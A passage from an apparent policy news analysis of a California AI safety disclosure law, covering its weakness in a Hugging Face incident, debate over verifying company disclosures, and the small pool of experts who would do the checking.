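By that standard, the act did poorly in the Hugging Face case, because the most important AI incident of the year fell outside the reports the state was entitled to receive. The attorney general had to seek information by subpoena and says he got little. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the act needs strengthening. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also call the act a critical first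 step, and think that early decisions on which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape its effect for years.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, sees the lack of systematic verification as a reason not to copy the act nationally. Both sides agree that disclosure needs checking, but they disagree over whether California can add the checks later. The November suit suggests that a determined attorney general can do some of this checking under older laws, but only after something has gone wrong.

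Whoever does the checking will draw on a small group of experts. Sophie Williams of GovAI worked on both the Carnegie report and the proposal for embedded evaluators. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.
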